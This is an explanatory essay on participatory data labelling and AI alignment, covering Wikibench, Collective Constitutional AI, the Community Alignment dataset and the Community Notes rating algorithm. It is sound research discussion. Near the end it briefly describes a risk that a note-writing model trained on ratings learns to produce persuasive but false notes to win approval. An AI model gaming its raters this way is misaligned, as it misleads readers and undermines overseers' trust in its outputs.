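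Later, the editors excluded edits that administrators had hidden from public view, so that everyone could inspect the data. They also added a warning that the dataset isn't a representative sample of Wikipedia edits. The editors could settle such questions within days, whereas Ali, in Sofia, would have had to send them to a client in Spain. When a definition changes, though, labels made before the change may need rechecking.

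To test the Wikibench labels, Kuo and colleagues had the field-study editors relabel 90 edits that already had Wikilabels labels. The two sets differed on 33 edits. Five other editors then judged those 33 through Wikipedia's ordinary process, without seeing either set, and their consensus tended to match the Wikibench labels. The test is small, and it favours labels that come from discussion, because the five editors also discussed theirs. But if a label is supposed to express a community's view, it makes sense to check whether other members reach the same view by their usual methods.

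Keeping the individual labels preserves human label variation, and the confidence ratings help separate ambiguous edits from real differences of opinion. For example, some editors thought one edit broke a style rule, while others thought it made the text easier to read. The dataset may understate such disagreement, because editors gave many of their labels on pages that already showed everyone else's. One participant worried that the "small guys" would follow the "big guys".

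The new labels also changed which of two models looked better. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed Revert-Risk, which predicts whether editors will undo an edit, to replace an older model called ORES, which had learned from editors' labels. In the developers' own tests, on records of undone edits, Revert-Risk won in almost every case. On the Wikibench data, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a random damaging edit above a random harmless one.)

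People undo edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an edit that repaired vandalism, and Revert-Risk flagged the repair. ORES had an advantage in the test because it was trained on labels for the same question, but that was also the question the editors cared about.

### Whose community?

The twelve editors were volunteers who mostly patrolled Wikipedia every day. Neither readers nor newcomers whose edits the patrollers remove helped write the definition of damage.

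The people a system affects are often excluded. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) reviewed research on robots for autistic people. Most of the studies didn't include autistic people in the design stage, and nearly a fifth didn't include their perspectives at any stage.

A community's rules can also cause harm when someone applies them elsewhere. Kuo and colleagues cite research showing that crowdsourced datasets systematically label harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. A forum whose members write that way could build its own test set and find this problem in a moderation model before adopting it. But the same test set would work poorly for another forum. Norms differ even among Wikipedias. One editor said that English articles are full of categories, while on the Dutch Wikipedia it is "almost a crime" to have more than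 ten.

Kuo and colleagues propose keeping decisions at the level where people share norms. They studied only the English Wikipedia, partly because each language community adopts its own moderation tools. This approach works less well for a chatbot that serves many countries, because its developers would have to decide which communities count before giving each one a separate model.

### Ten members with 70 percent of the votes

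Suppose the news site lets a community of 100 readers decide whether sarcasm counts as an attack. They cast 900 votes on 90 similar comments. Ten enthusiasts cast 63 votes each, together 70 percent of the total, and the other 90 members cast three each. On average, each comment therefore gets seven votes from enthusiasts and three from everyone else.

Eight of the ten enthusiasts consider this kind of sarcasm harmless, and 63 of the other 90 members consider it an attack. Everyone votes consistently.

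| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every vote | Harmless, by 585 votes to 315 |
| Give each member one vote | Attack, by 65 members to 35 |
| Let 11 randomly chosen members decide by majority | Attack, about 86 percent of the time |
| Require 84 percent of all votes | No decision |
| Require a majority of both enthusiasts and others | No decision, because 20 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other say "attack" |
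| Discuss until there is a consensus | Depends on the arguments and on who turns up |

Counting votes gives the opposite result from counting members, with the same 65 percent majority. "No decision" isn't neutral, because the site still has to show or hide the comments. If it shows them by default, the enthusiasts get their way with the support of 35 members.

Enthusiasts may deserve some extra influence because they have seen more comments and are more likely to recognise a running joke. On questions of fact, the site could test whether they are more accurate and weight their votes accordingly. But it is hard to see why someone who votes 21 times as often should have 21 times the influence over how rude is too rude.

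Enthusiasts can still dominate when a community discusses labels without voting, because they will probably write most of the comments on the talk page. Wikibench had no strongly dominant contributor. All twelve participants gave more than the required 50 labels, and half gave over three times that number. But the researchers had recruited them and set a minimum for everyone, so contributions to an open project would probably be less even.

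### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that an AI judge applies when it compares answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had the public supply the principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

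The researchers then used the votes to choose statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, or better, so public input didn't make the model less capable. This is little evidence of whether the model did what the voters wanted. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

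*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone. The voting software, Polis, partly addresses this because it can sort voters into groups with similar opinions and pick out the statements that all the groups support. But a small minority whose members don't vote alike on other questions may not show up as a group.

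Another complaint is that the company remained in charge. In 1969, the planner Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation, with citizen control at the top and consultation in the middle, where she classed it as a form of tokenism. Anthropic's experiment was a consultation. The public voted, but the researchers decided which statements became principles and how to word them, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the results. In 2024, it did add one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. So the public had some influence, but not authority in Coyne's sense.

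### Offering people a real choice

Voters can also lack power because of the options they are given. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the annotators can choose only among four secular answers, no one can tell from their votes how many wanted a religious one.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the values in the answers people choose with those in the answers language models give. They surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, such as traditional or secular values, or self-expression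 or security. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and used another model to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' scores covered only 41 percent of the range of the people's scores.

Part of that gap is probably due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension was based on only about seven prompts, while each model answered every prompt. Averages over fewer choices vary more, so people would look more diverse than models even if their underlying preferences varied just as little.

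The answers offered for comparison affect which values a model can learn. When researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time. This rose to 60 percent when they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values. Models trained on the more varied sets could learn any of the values tested. They beat the original model on the chosen value roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained on ordinary sets. A language model both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiments show that models can learn these values but don't show whether people would like the outcome.

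Zhang and colleagues used this method for the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choices in 44 percent of the comparisons. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country.

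Despite the name, the annotators aren't a community in the Wikipedia sense. They couldn't rewrite the task, and developers don't have to follow their preferences. But the dataset does record where they disagreed, and a fairer decision rule would need that record.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), gives its contributors a direct say. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. An early version required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

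rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favourable ratings are in general, i_u is how lenient this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's slant, f_n. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings, so nobody has to declare a political side. According to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the viewpoints closely match the division between left and right. Only i_n counts towards showing the note.

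Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out μ and leniency:

| | Helpful, say the 80 | Helpful, say the 20 | Helpful, all ratings | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Second note | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |

The first note does better on a simple count of the ratings. In the formula, i_n + f_n = 0.95 and i_n − f_n = 0.15 for that note, so its score is 0.55 and its slant is 0.40. The second note has no slant and keeps its full score of 0.75. In effect, the formula gives each side equal weight, however many raters it has.

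In this simplified version, a note that pleased everyone on one side and half of the other would also score 0.75, so the rule isn't a strict veto. The real algorithm is more demanding because it penalises the general terms five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms, and so attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. To score well, a note needs helpful ratings from people with varied viewpoints.

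Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without notes. Notes selected by the algorithm made people 41 percent less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22 percent for notes that had passed the 84 percent vote. But the team used this survey to choose among eight algorithms, so the 41 percent result may be partly luck. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction was 26 percent. Democrats and Republicans also found the algorithm's notes more helpful than those selected by the older methods, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively.

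Agreement across a divide still doesn't guarantee truth, and an accurate note will stay hidden if one side refuses to accept it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97 percent were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about those notes, but it can't show how many accurate notes never won enough support.

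The 2022 algorithm also modelled only one dimension of disagreement. If people on the left and right share a prejudice against a religious minority, a note that reflects that prejudice could pass as a point of agreement. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

Active raters have more influence here too. In the early data, the average rater had given 21 ratings but the median rater only 8. To keep out careless or malicious raters, the algorithm ignored anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66 percent of the time. This rule and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. For this check, the algorithm counted only ratings made before a note's result was published, which made it hard to pass by copying others. The rule would also exclude someone who honestly disagreed with most results.

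### Training a model on the community's ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting language models write notes while only people rate them, and training the models on those ratings. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices, so a larger group can outvote a smaller one. Here, the reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a note, and a program would use those predictions to calculate the note's score across viewpoints. The second note in the table would then earn the higher reward.

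Li, De and colleagues also list ways this could go wrong. A model might learn to write persuasive notes that are false, or bland ones that offend nobody. It might produce more notes than volunteers can rate, or discourage people from writing their own.

Li and Bakker ran a field test with a language model that they had instructed to write notes but not trained on the ratings. It wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. X showed 13 percent of the AI's notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The AI often started later because it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes had less time to collect ratings.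 When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, have since trained a version of the Grok language model on Community Notes data to write notes people will find helpful. Other models in their system choose which posts to address, reject weak drafts and withdraw notes that do poorly early on. In June 2026, the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X showed to everyone. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI-written proposals and 30 percent had only human-written ones.

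We can't tell from these results how much the training contributed, because the system also selects posts and filters its drafts. Success is also measured by the ratings that the model learned to win, so the figures could have gone up if the model had become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Fact-checkers who don't take part in the ratings could check a random sample of the model's notes for accuracy.

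The contributors have more power than Anthropic's voters did, since no note appears without their ratings. X still designs the algorithm that turns the ratings into decisions, but it publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check how the algorithm uses the ratings.

The contributors are also unpaid, although their ratings now help train a company's model. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues used the term "participation-washing" for projects that present people's involvement as empowering while extracting work from them. Wikipedia's volunteers faced a milder version of this problem, since labelling took time away from editing. Wikibench reduced the burden by collecting labels while editors were already checking edits, and the labels were used to test tools that the editors rely on.

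Miller and colleagues try to waste less of the raters' time. Their system produced 52 percent of displayed notes using only 22 percent of all ratings, partly because it can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. But this means three early raters can end a note's chances of being displayed before most people have seen it. They also suggest that volunteers find it satisfying when a note they rated goes on display, and that this may keep them involved, but they don't report whether it does.
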